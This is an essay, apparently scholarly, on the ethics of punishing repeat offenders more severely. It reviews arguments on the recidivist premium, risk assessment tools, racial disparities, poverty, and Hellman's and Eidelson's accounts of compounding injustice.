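In the fraud case, the first man's record raises his minimum sentence by only a little over half, which is within the limit that Roberts and Lee accept. But the same grid exceeds that limit for some less serious crimes. At offence level 12, for example, the longest records triple the minimum.

State guidelines often increase sentences by much more. Lewis (2021), in *The Paradox of Recidivism*, reports that prior convictions increase punishment six-fold on average in states with sentencing guidelines, and argues that courts should give repeat offenders a discount instead. Someone could accept every argument above and still think many American sentences are unjust. Defenders of those sentences would need another justification, such as preventing crime.

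### What this person did

Another reason to count convictions is that they are specific to the defendant. When a risk instrument adds points for being male, it bases a man's score partly on what other men have done. Starr (2013), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, points out that such tools estimate the average reoffending rate of people who share the defendant's characteristics, and that any one person's behavior is much less certain. Many of these tools give a young man without a job a higher score however well he has behaved, but they add points for prior convictions only if he has some.

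A court assigning blame can use a criminal record as individual evidence of past conduct, but a prediction based on the record is still a generalisation about a group. Three theft convictions are good evidence that a man stole three times. To conclude that he will probably steal again, a court has to rely on what other people with three convictions did, much as it would if it used his age or employment. Arrests and pending charges are weaker evidence for both blame and prediction, because they don't establish that he did anything.

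Members of the public seem to see the record as different from group traits. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) surveyed 90 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants strongly agreed that a defendant's number of prior offences could ethically affect the decision, and most participants strongly rejected the use of race. Opinions on gender were mixed, but on average participants thought it should not count.

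The participants then compared pairs of hypothetical defendants and chose which one deserved more leniency. On average they favoured people with fewer priors, but they also favoured women and non-white defendants, although they had said that gender and race were irrelevant. Liberal participants gave race a relatively large weight in these choices, while conservatives gave it almost none. People may reject race as a reason for harsher treatment without wanting courts to ignore it completely. The sample was small and unrepresentative. About 65 per cent of participants were liberal, and only about eight were Black.

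Brand also reports substantial public support for longer sentences for repeat offenders. Counting the record therefore matches many people's sense of fairness, but public support doesn't prove that the practice is fair. As Brand notes, people may be assuming that reoffending reveals a bad character, a claim that lacks evidence.

### Blame and risk

People who want sentences to reflect blame and people who want them to prevent crime can both use the record. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) make this point in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, drawing on earlier work by Skeem and the psychologist John Monahan. Past crimes make people seem more to blame for a new one and also make another more likely. Leaving school early also increases the risk of reoffending, but it doesn't make anyone more to blame for a burglary. This helps explain why criminal history is the least controversial input to a risk instrument.

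Skeem and Lowenkamp favour limiting retributivism, in which blame sets the range of permissible sentences and risk determines the choice within it. If an offender deserves between five and nine years, a judge might choose eight because the risk of reoffending is high, but could never choose ten. A risk factor such as schooling could affect the choice within that range but could not change the range itself.

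A criminal record can raise the sentencing range and then push the sentence towards the top of that range. The same convictions would lengthen one sentence twice, though a defender of this practice can say that each increase has its own reason. The Sentencing Council warns English judges against double counting factors they have already considered in assessing culpability. A court that used the record to assess both blame and risk would need to decide how much of the second increase the first had already covered.

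Offenders who are more likely to reoffend can also be less blameworthy. Von Hirsch cites research for the US Parole Commission that linked passing bad cheques and stealing cars, two of the least serious federal crimes, with higher rates of reoffending. A system based only on risk could imprison a persistent cheque forger and release a first offender who had committed a grave crime, while a system based on desert would do the opposite. Although arrests without convictions predicted reoffending, the commission left them out of its prediction score for ethical reasons.

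Information about risk may make people pay less attention to blame. In a small experiment, Starr asked people to sentence two fictional defendants for slightly different versions of the same crime. Those who saw no risk scores tended to give more time to the defendant whose crime was more blameworthy, even though that defendant was the lower risk. Those who saw the scores did the reverse. Judges might behave differently, but the result suggests a reason to be more cautious about factors that bear only on risk.

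### The line between a record and poverty

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, said that sentences should rest on the crime, its circumstances and "the defendant's history of criminal conduct", not on unchangeable factors or crimes that had not happened. Starr objects to using gender, employment, education and family background to decide whether and how long someone goes to prison. She argues that openly adding time because someone is poor sends the message that the system is rigged. According to Skeem and Lowenkamp, she accepts criminal history as a legitimate ground. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt would exclude criminal history as well. He calls it "a proxy for race", though he uses "proxy" more loosely than the strict definition allows.

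Poverty affects who acquires a record, and Starr and Holder's position has to account for that. Suppose two men who grew up equally poor in the same district commit the same fraud. One has two theft convictions and the other has none. A tool that counts poverty raises both men's scores, while a rule that counts convictions lengthens only the first man's sentence. The second man has good reason to prefer the rule based on convictions, even if poverty made the first man's thefts more likely. Counting convictions rather than poverty protects people from extra punishment simply for being poor, but if poor people have more convictions on average, they will still serve more time on average.

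Requiring a conviction before counting an offence offers less protection when the conviction depended on money. A defendant who pleaded guilty because he couldn't afford bail may have been innocent, or may have had a defence that a richer defendant would have used.

Neither Starr nor Holder can defend the line just by saying that people control their records. Skeem and Lowenkamp report that Starr would allow factors "within the defendant's control", but add that she doesn't explain how to separate life choices from bad luck. A man may be unemployed because he quit or because his factory closed, and he may steal out of greed or hunger. Holder's objection to unchangeable factors would seem to exclude the record as well, since nobody can change an old conviction at sentencing. He could reply that the defendant could have avoided the conviction, but a man who quit his job could have avoided unemployment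 too.

The better reason for treating stealing and quitting a job differently is that only stealing is wrong. This distinction depends on blame, so it is only as strong as the case for blaming people more when they reoffend.

### Blame under unequal conditions

Poverty may reduce that blame. Bowers (2021), in *What If Nothing Works?*, describes someone whom courts repeatedly jail for jumping subway turnstiles, for terms that rise from weeks to months. Bowers argues that at some point the repetition is a sign of need rather than a reason for more punishment. Many retributivists accept that people are less to blame when they have few lawful options, because obeying the law is harder for them.

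In 1981 von Hirsch noted that many desert theorists wanted judges to ignore social and economic circumstances that made temptation harder to resist. He feared that judges would otherwise investigate defendants' whole lives. He later acknowledged that his 1976 book had not adequately discussed how deprivation affects culpability.

A defender of the premium can treat poverty and repetition as separate questions. If deprivation reduces blame by a quarter, a poor first offender might serve 9 months instead of 12, and a poor repeat offender 18 instead of 24. Both sentences are shorter because of poverty, but the repeat offender still serves longer. This argument works if poverty affects how much someone is to blame for each crime but not what repeating the crime shows about them.

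Roberts's argument fits that reply best, since a poor person who has been convicted knows as well as a rich one that theft is a crime. Von Hirsch's fits less well because he excuses a first lapse partly on the ground that everyone faces pressure and temptation, and someone who is still hungry faces the same pressure at the fifth theft as at the first. The character argument treats a record as evidence of bad character, but poverty could explain the same record. Lee's duty to rearrange one's life is hard to meet without money or a place to live, and Lee accepts that the state also has obligations to offenders and may share the blame when they reoffend.

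To make any of these adjustments, a judge would have to ask about the defendant's income, work and housing. Otherwise, the judge couldn't tell whether someone who jumped the turnstile ten times did it to get to work or for fun. Starr wants to keep such facts out of risk scores. Her objection to punishing people for poverty wouldn't apply here, because the judge would be using the facts to shorten a sentence, but her broader ideal of treatment that doesn't depend on socioeconomic status might.

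## The case against adding punishment for a record

A court can shorten a repeat offender's sentence because of poverty and still leave in place the recidivist premium, the extra punishment for having a record. Some scholars want courts to drop the premium, and a few think a record should usually make a sentence shorter.

### Harcourt's claim about race

Many progressives want to reduce prison populations by using risk instruments to choose low-risk prisoners for release. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt (2015) argues that this would make the racial imbalance in prisons worse, because risk "has collapsed into prior criminal history" and criminal history "has become a proxy for race".

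Harcourt supports the first step with a history of prediction tools. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003) describes how they came to rely on fewer and fewer facts. Burgess's 1928 test had twenty-one factors, and his study sorted prisoners into types such as "hobo" and "farm boy". By the 1970s the US Parole Commission used only seven: prior convictions, prior incarcerations, age at first commitment, earlier parole revocations, drug history, employment, and whether the offence involved car theft or cheques. Most of these concern past offending. The federal sentencing guidelines then relied mainly on the current offence and the record. The American Judges Association's *Thinking About Criminal History* (2015) quotes the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton, who also finds that criminal history is the most common and most heavily weighted factor in risk tools.

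However, "collapsed" is too strong for some instruments. *History, Race, and Prediction*, which discusses Harcourt's work, points out that the LSI-R, then the most popular tool, went back to using many factors. OxRec also uses income and neighbourhood.

Harcourt supports the second step with the racial makeup of the prison population. In 2000, Black Americans were about 13 per cent of the general population and 46.3 per cent of state and federal prisoners. *Re-Punished for the Past*, a report by The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, provides more direct evidence. Among people serving ten years or more in four states, Black prisoners had criminal history scores 26 per cent higher than those of white prisoners.

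Neither figure shows that the record is a proxy in the strict sense, predicting reoffending only because it stands in for race. Researchers have tested that claim, but Harcourt's argument requires only that race and records be correlated. If Black prisoners have longer records on average, a tool that relies on records will rate fewer of them as low risk, whatever the reason records predict reoffending.

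Suppose a prison holds 600 Black and 400 white prisoners, and a tool rates 20 per cent of the Black prisoners and 40 per cent of the white prisoners as low risk. Releasing everyone with that rating frees 120 Black and 160 white prisoners. The number of Black prisoners falls from 600 to 480, but their share of the prison population rises from 60 to 67 per cent, which is the result Harcourt fears. Slobogin (2024), in *Preventive Justice*, defends risk tools partly because they could reduce the number of people of every ethnicity in jail and prison. Harcourt and Slobogin could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the share or the total matters more.

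According to Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010), Harcourt also cites a precedent from the 1970s, when mental hospitals turned to risk in deciding whom to confine. The non-white share of admissions rose from 18.3 per cent in 1968 to 31.7 per cent in 1978. The figures fit his warning, though they can't show how much of the rise came from the use of risk. He also expects a "ratchet effect", in which people in high-risk groups suffer lasting damage to their work, schooling and families.

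The Marquette commentary shares some of Harcourt's doubts about early release but argues that relying on records is much less pernicious than relying openly on race, as some parole boards did between the 1930s and the 1970s. Harcourt's argument shows that counting records has a disparate impact, but a critic who also calls it unfair needs a reason to think the record shouldn't count in the first place.

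### Lewis's case for a discount

Lewis's 2021 article supplies such a reason without relying on race. Its argument has five premises:

1. Nobody has shown that the premium makes the public safer.
2. The theories on which repeat offenders deserve more punishment are circular or otherwise unsound.
3. Courts should punish offenders, relative to one another, according to how much ill will their crimes show.
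4. A crime shows less ill will when the offender had stronger incentives to commit it.
5. A conviction strengthens those incentives, because it makes an honest living harder to get.

Lewis concludes that judges should presume that a prior conviction is a reason for a shorter sentence. The first two premises would only justify equal sentences for first and repeat offenders, but adding the other three would justify shorter sentences for repeat offenders.

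Suppose two women each steal $400 from a shop. One has a steady job and could have earned the money in a few days. The other has been applying for work for months, but employers turn her down whenever they see her old conviction. On Lewis's view, the first woman's theft shows more disregard for the shopkeeper, because she had less reason to steal.

The fifth premise depends on collateral consequences, the legal and social penalties that follow a conviction outside the sentence. Lewis discusses the stigma that job applicants face, interrupted working lives, and the loss of welfare and housing. In the United States, people with a conviction can also lose the right to vote, a driving licence or the chance to adopt, although the rules vary by state and offence.

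The fourth premise doesn't hold for every incentive. A contract killer paid a million dollars has a stronger incentive than one paid ten thousand, but hardly anyone would call the first killing less malicious. Incentives plausibly reduce blame when they come from need or a lack of lawful options, but not when they come from a bigger reward. Lewis's argument is therefore stronger for theft than for rape or assault, since losing a job doesn't give anyone a comparable reason to commit those crimes.

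Because the argument depends on current law, a legislature could weaken it by repealing collateral consequences. Murray (2020), in *Are Collateral Consequences Deserved*, proposes using desert to limit the consequences themselves. But a sentencing judge can't repeal a housing rule or make an employer disregard a conviction. As long as those barriers remain, Lewis can argue that the judge should take them into account.

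A discount would reverse current practice. The increase that Lewis reports for guideline states averages six-fold overall, but in some states it averages ten-fold, and for some offences the guidelines recommend sentences 100 times as severe for people with the worst records as for first offenders. The Sentencing Project's figures for sentences of ten years or more are much lower. Among people with records, the record accounted for 63 per cent of the sentence on average in Maryland, 45 per cent in Pennsylvania, 41 per cent in Washington and 30 per cent in Minnesota. Those shares mean that a record made sentences about 1.4 to 2.7 times as long. A likely reason these figures are lower is that long sentences mostly follow serious crimes, for which even first offenders get many years, so a record multiplies the total by less.

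A discount would also reverse the gap between groups A and B. If people with long records got 9 months and everyone else got 12, the average sentence in A would be 0.9 months shorter than in B, since −3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −0.9.

### Who should get the shorter sentence

In *Risk-Based Sentencing and the Principles of Punishment*, Lewis (2022) examines sentences based on risk scores. He grants their supporters, for the sake of argument, that the tools are reliable, that judges will use them only to shorten sentences, and that limiting retributivism, which allows a range of deserved sentences, is correct.

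Lewis argues that limiting retributivism allows a range of punishments only because nobody knows exactly what an offender deserves. If so, nobody can be sure that the existing guidelines stay within the deserved range. Judges who might be punishing too much or too little should strongly prefer to punish too little. Social and economic disadvantage also reduces the punishment that most offenders should receive. The least advantaged therefore have the best claim to a shorter sentence, but they also tend to have the highest risk scores.

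If the range for a crime is five to nine years, a risk tool might recommend five for an offender with savings and a family business, and nine for one with neither. Lewis would give the shorter sentence to the second offender, because he is confident that disadvantage reduces the punishment a person deserves. This is consistent with his uncertainty about how much punishment people deserve, since someone can know that one of two people is less to blame without knowing the exact sentence either deserves.

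He leaves prior convictions out of this second argument. He thinks much of it applies to them, but says the case against punishing repeat offenders more harshly needs separate arguments, which the 2021 article tries to provide.

### Abolition, or leniency for some

In a 2024 article in the *Tulane Law Review*, Guha Krishnamurthi argues for abolishing the added punishment for a record without replacing it with a discount. He thinks people who have served their sentences should return to society as full members with their rights restored, so the state needs a rigorous justification for treating them differently. He finds no such justification in what offenders deserve, in deterrence, in incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up), or in practical aims such as making sentences consistent and predictable.

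In *Less for Recidivists?*, the philosopher Thomas Søbirk Petersen argues for a narrower conclusion, that retributivists have a reason to punish some repeat offenders less than some first offenders. He builds on the point that people with few lawful options are less to blame, and assumes that blame is reduced below some threshold of worthwhile opportunities. Punishment leaves some people below that threshold through stigma, legal exclusions and what happens to them in prison. Petersen doesn't say where the threshold lies or whether other considerations outweigh this reason for punishing less.

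Many people with convictions never offend again, which suggests that they had enough opportunities to stay out of crime. Petersen cites Danish figures showing that about 70 per cent of first offenders had no new conviction within two years of release. He replies that those who do reoffend have usually served the longest first sentences, so they have lost more. People also praise former prisoners for staying out of trouble, which would be odd if it were easy.

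Petersen gives more weight to the objection that repeat offenders brought the loss on themselves. A man who takes a pill knowing it will later force him to commit a violent crime is to blame for that crime, even though he can't stop himself by then. Committing a first offence might be like taking the pill. Petersen answers that the first offence may have come from poverty, and that few people know beforehand how much a conviction will limit their opportunities or how prison will affect them.

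That answer works best for the second crime. By the third, the offender has learned the consequences of a conviction, and Roberts argues that people who know more are more to blame. Petersen replies that offenders gain this knowledge by being punished, and that the punishment also takes away opportunities. The knowledge increases their blame while the lost opportunities reduce it, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is usually larger.

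### When repetition signals need

Bowers drew his example of the fare evader from his work as a public defender in the Bronx. His client had well over thirty convictions for jumping subway turnstiles, and prosecutors offered a plea deal of nine months in jail. Bowers said in frustration that everyone would be better off if the city gave the man a lifetime transit pass.

Bowers thinks the client's record suggests the opposite of the usual theory, that he knew the law and defied it, because the punishment had long outweighed the benefit of the crime. Even if police caught him only once in every hundred jumps, nine months in jail would come to almost three days for each free ride. Someone who keeps offending despite that penalty is probably short of money, mentally ill or acting under a compulsion.

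A long record suggests need only if the crime brings the offender little relative to the punishment risked. A burglar who makes thousands of dollars from each break-in and rarely gets caught may be right that the crime is worth the risk, so a long record is little evidence of need. Bowers would give some long-term offenders a "crime license" that protects them from arrest and punishment for a particular offence. He limits this proposal to minor offences such as drug possession, begging, unlicensed street vending and prostitution.

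People might commit extra crimes to earn a licence. Bowers replies that a legislature could require so much prior punishment that no rational person would seek one, or could keep recipients from knowing they had one. He describes the proposal as almost entirely unproven. His best evidence comes from clinics in Switzerland and elsewhere that give drug users free narcotics under medical supervision. He reports that overdose deaths fell sharply, but those clinics also provide care, which a licence to jump turnstiles would not.

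### Does the premium prevent crime?

Someone who rejects every theory of desert could still support the premium because it protects the public. The threat of a longer sentence might deter people from reoffending. Lewis's own account of incentives seems to support this, since people with more reason to steal may need a stronger threat to stop them.

How well a sentence deters crime depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the sentence's length. Petersen cites the legal scholar David Dana, who argued in 2001 that if police are more likely to catch repeat offenders, deterrence doesn't require longer sentences for them. If the chance of capture is 10 per cent for a first offender and 20 per cent for someone police already know, a 24-month sentence for the first and a 12-month sentence for the second both have an expected penalty of 2.4 months.

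Recidivist penalties also can't deter people who don't know about them. *Shocking Sentences* (Meixner, 2024) links defendants' surprise at these penalties to a common failure to grasp how fast compounding quantities grow. Meixner would prefer to reduce the penalties, but also suggests giving people clearer notice of them. Clearer notice could make them a better deterrent, so this evidence counts against current practice more than against recidivist penalties in general.

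Incapacitation is harder for the critics to dismiss, because a burglar in prison can't break into houses. Lewis replies that another seller may take over an imprisoned drug dealer's corner, that prisoners commit crimes against each other, and that imprisoning many people from one neighbourhood may cause more crime there. The first point applies to drug markets, but nobody replaces an imprisoned man who beat his partner. On the second, official figures do tend to miss crimes between prisoners, but Lewis doesn't show that there are as many of them as the burglar would have committed outside.

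Lewis calls this part of his argument a "possibility proof", meaning that the premium might fail to reduce crime, and says future research could vindicate it. Krishnamurthi is firmer, but his draft concedes that added incarceration may bring some benefits of this kind, according to a quotation in a reader's comment on the criminal-law blog post *What About The “Recidivism Premium”?* (Simple Justice, 2023).

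Adding prison time for a record probably prevents less crime as sentences lengthen. The Sentencing Project cites research that criminal careers typically end within about ten years, so a decade added to a twenty-year sentence may confine someone who would have stopped offending anyway. This is a good argument against very large increases, but a weak one against adding a year to a 25-year-old burglar's sentence.

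Prison could also make people more likely to reoffend after release, which would offset some of the crime it prevents. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, an advocacy group on the other side of the debate, objected in 2022 that policymakers had based this claim on a single unpublished manuscript by the economist Michael Mueller-Smith, whose findings conflicted with other research.

Because the evidence is so uncertain, much depends on which side has the burden of proof. Krishnamurthi puts it on defenders of the premium, because extra prison time certainly causes suffering and its benefits are in doubt. Defenders can answer that crime causes suffering too, and that future victims would be among those harmed if ending the premium turned out to be a mistake.

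### First offenders and likely victims

Ending the added punishment for a record need not harm first offenders if courts give everyone the shorter sentence that first offenders now receive. But a strict rule against considering records would also stop courts from showing leniency for a first offence. Another reader of the Simple Justice post asked whether courts would have to scrap programmes that let first-time defendants avoid prosecution.

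A discount for people with records raises a more serious problem, because a first offender could complain of serving 12 months when someone with five convictions serves 9 for the same crime. Lewis can reply that the first offender had better options, but a homeless teenager with a clean record may have had fewer than an accountant with previous convictions. Petersen's version avoids this problem by applying the same threshold of opportunity to both, so a first offender who falls below it also has a claim to leniency. The record then matters only as evidence of lost opportunities, and a court with better evidence of them wouldn't need it.

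The interests of likely victims also matter, and many of them live in the same poor neighbourhoods as the offenders. Lewis's plan to shorten sentences for the least advantaged would return some of the people most likely to reoffend to those neighbourhoods sooner. He answers that mass imprisonment has already damaged these places, sometimes in ways that increase crime. Whether shorter sentences would make residents safer on balance is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between drug selling and armed robbery.

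Petersen suggests that the state could punish repeat offenders less and still protect potential victims by putting offenders in rehabilitation programmes, with or without their consent. But compulsory programmes also restrict freedom, and an offender might see little difference between a year of punishment and a year of treatment in a locked facility.

### Every repeat offender, or only some?

Only Krishnamurthi's argument covers all repeat offenders. Under it, the man with three prison terms in the fraud case would get the same guideline range as someone with no record, whether he was rich or poor. It also needs the most support, because it fails if even one theory of desert or public safety justifies modest extra punishment for a record.

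The other arguments depend on what convictions have done to people. A fraudster who leaves prison with savings and friends willing to hire him has lost little, so Petersen gives no reason to punish him less. Bowers's proposal doesn't cover him either, since fraud can pay well. Lewis's presumption would reduce his punishment at first, but the reason for doing so disappears once a prosecutor shows that he had many options.

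Courts could give a discount to everyone with a record or investigate each defendant's circumstances. Suppose that 80 of every 100 repeat offenders have lost important opportunities because of their convictions, and 20 have not. A general discount would give those 20 leniency they don't deserve, while a general premium would lengthen the sentences of the 80 whose circumstances call for shorter ones. Lewis and Bowers both think a court should prefer undeserved leniency to undeserved punishment, which favours the general discount if the real proportions are similar. If the proportions were reversed, the discount would be harder to justify this way, because 80 people would receive undeserved leniency.

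Investigating each case would be more accurate, but defendants would have to show which jobs and homes they had lost because of a conviction, and the poorest would find that hardest. A court that couldn't investigate might still stop adding punishment for a record and reduce sentences only in the clearest cases, such as a man with thirty convictions for failing to pay a subway fare.

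## Whether using a record shaped by injustice wrongs the defendant

Two defendants can have the same criminal record for very different reasons. Under Deborah Hellman's principle of compounding injustice, if injustice contributed to one defendant's record, the court has a reason to be more lenient with that defendant that it doesn't have with the other.

### The principle

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, asks how people should treat a victim of injustice whom they deal with, even if they had no part in the injustice. Most other writing on past injustice is about how to compensate the victims or build fairer institutions. An actor compounds an injustice by making its harm worse and taking the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. Hellman argues that compounding an injustice always counts against an action, though other reasons can outweigh it.

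In one of her examples, a life insurer sets a price for Amy, whose partner has abused her. The abuse makes her more likely than other women to die in the coming year. Leaving him doesn't remove the danger, because women who leave are especially likely to be killed. If the insurer charges Amy more for this reason, it uses abuse that someone else committed to set her price, and the abuse then costs her money in addition to the harm it has already done.

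In another example, Aliyah went to a bad school because money was divided unjustly between districts, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The employer is responding to her skills and may know nothing about the school. Hellman still thinks the employer compounds the injustice, because it chose its hiring criteria in a society where some people lack skills through no fault of their own. The employer is less responsible than the state but bears some responsibility.

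Making a victim of injustice worse off doesn't by itself compound the injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts Hellman's example of a business that opens near a competitor weakened by a robbery. The new business adds to the harm the robbery did, but it compounds the injustice only if it opens because of the robbery or the competitor's resulting trouble.

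A court that adds months to a sentence because of a record meets both conditions if the record results from injustice. The record is the court's reason for the extra months, and those months add to the harm the injustice has already done to the defendant.

Hellman doesn't say exactly how much weight this reason has. In Amy's case she thinks it should prevail, because the insurer could charge all its customers slightly more instead. Customers might then leave for cheaper rivals, so she suggests a law that binds every insurer, and many states have one. In hiring, the principle might help only applicants who fall just short of their competitors. Other reasons can also outweigh it entirely. For example, someone can justifiably leave an abusive partner even if the partner became abusive after suffering abuse.

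Courts have stronger reasons against leniency than insurers do. An insurer can spread the cost of leniency over thousands of customers, but if a court releases a burglar a year early and he breaks into another house, one household suffers most of the harm. That household may be in the same poor district and may be a victim of the same injustice. In the fraud case, a reason strong enough only to settle close decisions might justify sentencing the repeat offender at the bottom of his own range, but not at the bottom of a first offender's.

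The principle covers injustice, but Hellman is open to extending it to bad luck, though she is less confident about that. She describes Brett, whose father and brother are in prison and who is seeking parole for a crime he committed at eighteen. If data show that prisoners with criminal relatives reoffend more often, the parole board could count his family against him. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't may have a reason to avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice.

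### Three records

Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. If sexist managers give women poor reviews, a hiring tool built on those reviews will underrate women who do the job as well as men, and more honest reviews would fix the error. But if discrimination has pushed Black workers into low-wage jobs, data on their earnings may be correct, and better data won't help them get a loan. Hellman thinks scholars have concentrated on inaccurate data, although injustice reflected in accurate data will remain a problem as data improve.

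Criminal records can contain injustice of both kinds. Suppose police arrest a man for carrying a little cannabis because they patrol his district heavily, while people in a quiet suburb carry just as much and are never stopped. A risk instrument that counts arrests will rate him as more likely to offend than they are. The arrest did happen, but it is a poor measure of how his conduct compares with theirs. Giving arrests less weight would both make the score more accurate and compound less injustice. How often policing distorts records this way is an empirical question.

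A conviction can be accurate and still come from injustice. To extend Hellman's example, suppose Aliyah can't find work and steals tools from a building site to sell. Her theft conviction is accurate, so correcting errors in the data would not change her score, and people with theft convictions may well be more likely to steal again. If the unjust funding of her school led to the theft, the principle gives a later court a reason not to add months to her sentence for that conviction.

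An accountant who grew up in comfort and embezzled from clients has a record that injustice did not shape, so the principle gives the court no reason to discount it. The principle is much narrower in this respect than Krishnamurthi's argument for ending the premium altogether.

The principle also explains how some people in group A could have a grievance that most people in group B lack, even though the court gives everyone with a long record the same 24 months. Suppose injustice caused 200 of the 600 long records in A and 50 of the 300 in B. If courts could identify those 250 people and give them 12 months instead, the average sentence would fall from 19.2 months to 16.8 in A and from 15.6 to 15 in B. The gap would halve, from 3.6 months to 1.8. The other 400 people with long records in A would still get 24 months.

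Courts usually can't identify those people. Hellman replies to this kind of worry that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason gets weaker as the injustice becomes less certain. In this example, though, a judge who knew only a defendant's group would think a long record twice as likely to be due to injustice in A as in B. Acting on that evidence would mean giving people in A shorter sentences because of their group. A court could avoid this by reducing the premium for everyone, which would also benefit the accountant.

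That fits Hellman's broader use of the principle. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2018) argues that a policy with a disparate impact is sometimes wrong because it compounds injustice. Whoever makes the policy then has to justify it as a whole, but doesn't have to trace the history of every person it affects.

### When the victim of injustice has also done wrong

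Amy did nothing wrong, and neither did Aliyah when the employer turned her down. But Aliyah's schooling led to a criminal record only because she then stole the tools. Since most people from bad schools never steal, a defender of the premium can argue that the extra months are a consequence of her choice to steal, not of how the state funded her education.

Hellman doesn't think every choice breaks the link. In another example, employers discriminate against Darnell because he is Black, and a lender later refuses him a mortgage because of his credit history, health and marital status. Hellman traces all three to the discrimination, although Darnell presumably made many choices that affected them. But choices like marrying late or missing a bill differ from those behind a criminal record, because they aren't crimes against anyone.

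The abusive partner is a closer comparison, because he is both a victim and a wrongdoer. Hellman thinks the abuse he suffered still counts in his favour, for example as a reason to give him time to get help, even though it doesn't oblige anyone to stay with him. By the same reasoning, the court would still have a reason to be lenient with Aliyah after her theft, but it would also have strong reasons not to be. This view is more plausible than the view that the theft makes her schooling irrelevant, at least when she stole out of need. It is much less plausible if she commits fraud twenty years later while in a well-paid job, because Hellman's definition covers only the immediate effects of an injustice.

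But if a theft doesn't break the link, the principle applies to more than the record. Aliyah's first theft was also an effect of the injustice, so punishing her for it at all would compound the injustice. Hellman could accept this, since the need to punish theft may outweigh the principle. But the principle would then support a shorter sentence for a first offender from an unjust background as well as for a repeat offender. It would be a general argument about injustice and punishment, much like the view that deprivation reduces blame.

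The arrest for cannabis is different. The man did break the law, but so did the people in the suburb, and they have no record. Police could arrest him because of his offence, but they arrested him rather than the others because of the heavy patrols. His record is therefore still a result of the policing, even though he broke the law. The case for discounting the arrest is even stronger if he had no cannabis and the officer made a mistake.

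A court also differs from Amy's insurer because it is part of the state, which may itself have caused the injustice. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the right to punish*, argue that injustice can undermine a state's standing to blame offenders. This complaint differs from Hellman's because it depends on who is blaming the offender. The owner of the stolen tools might be entitled to condemn Aliyah while the state that failed to educate her is not. But the complaint would apply as much to her first conviction as to her fifth, so it isn't specifically an objection to using a record either.

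### Eidelson's alternative

Eidelson agrees with Hellman that accurate predictions can be morally troubling, but he thinks the main trouble is their effect on society. He calls an inequality "patterned" when it follows a socially important trait such as race or gender. He argues that a patterned inequality does more damage than one of the same size that falls on people at random.

Stereotypes can confirm themselves. If employers use race to guess who has skills, people in the disfavoured group have less reason to acquire them, which makes the guess more accurate. People also tend to live near others of their own race and find work through them, so one person's setback hurts the prospects of friends and relatives. The public is also less sympathetic when hardship falls mainly on a stigmatised group. Eidelson contrasts the public response to crack in Black communities with the response to opioids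 in white ones.

Selecting people on merit keeps disadvantage going. An employer who knew exactly who would do each job best would still hire fewer people from groups that had worse opportunities in the past. Real predictions make this worse, because promising people from those groups often look less like the people who succeeded before.

Eidelson says the case for reducing racial inequality would be just as strong if the same inequality had come about innocently. His argument also doesn't depend on an employer or lender wronging the person they turn down. He argues that discrimination law protects that person because doing so reduces the inequality, and leaves out others who may be just as badly off because helping them wouldn't reduce it.

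For criminal records, this changes which defendants matter. A longer sentence for the embezzling accountant adds slightly to racial inequality if the accountant is Black, even though no injustice lies behind the conviction. If Aliyah is white, shortening her sentence doesn't reduce that inequality, however unjust her schooling was. Courts that cared only about the pattern might prefer to halve the premium for everyone, which would also halve the gap between A and B but would benefit Aliyah and the accountant equally.

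Eidelson's argument works only if a change reduces the inequality. He gives the example of a bank whose strict lending criteria exclude most Black applicants. If looser criteria led many new borrowers to lose their homes, the strict criteria might be better for racial equality. Shorter sentences could likewise worsen the inequality if they led to more burglaries in poor Black districts.

The argument is also easier to accept for jobs and loans, Eidelson's main subject, than for punishment. Anyone who thinks a sentence should fit what the offender did will object to setting it by its effects on other people. Another problem is that a court could reduce the gap between A and B by lengthening sentences in B. Eidelson can reply that he objects to patterned inequality partly because of the misery it causes, and longer sentences would cause more.

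### Explaining Amy's case without the principle

Eidelson also tries to show that Hellman's examples can be explained without her principle. He argues that part of their force comes from a general concern for the worse off, which holds that people should avoid adding to the burdens of those who already have more than their share through no fault of their own. Amy is one of them, but so is a woman who has the same life expectancy because of an inherited heart condition. This concern applies whether the person suffered a wrong or bad luck, and whether or not the new burden is related to the old one.

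Eidelson thinks the rest comes from what an action expresses. An insurer that treats domestic abuse as one more variable in a price formula can seem to accept the abuse as normal. He tests this idea with the case of a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. Someone denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is accurate only because of past injustice to others. The decision doesn't compound any injustice to her, but Eidelson finds it troubling in the same way as the insurer's pricing.

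If the problem is that the decision-maker seems to accept an injustice, there should be no problem when the decision doesn't rely on one. In Hellman's example, a state refuses early release to prisoners who suffered child abuse, because they reoffend more often. In Eidelson's version, the state instead gives everyone a personality test that measures violent tendencies, and one prisoner fails because child abuse affected his personality. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no objection to using it on this prisoner that wouldn't also apply to others who are as dangerous, as badly off and as responsible for their situation.

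By this standard, a theft conviction is more like the personality test than like a history of abuse. Eidelson says that criminal history would surely predict reoffending even if no injustice affected who had a record. A court that counts Aliyah's conviction is reacting to theft, and it would do the same in a society with perfect schools. Eidelson also recognises the objection that arrests from heavy patrols make some people look riskier than they are. A court that knew this and counted the arrests anyway could also seem to accept unfair policing, particularly to defendants with good reason to think officials don't take it seriously.

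Hellman replied in the same journal. She agreed that racial inequality does great harm and that people have an important reason not to entrench it, but denied that this fully explains the unease about prediction. She still thought it wrong to compound an injustice, regardless of what the action expressed. According to Eidelson, she suggested that this may be a point where their "intuitions lead in different directions" and invited readers to consult their own. Eidelson answered that readers should consider whether the general principle is plausible as well as their intuitions about each case.

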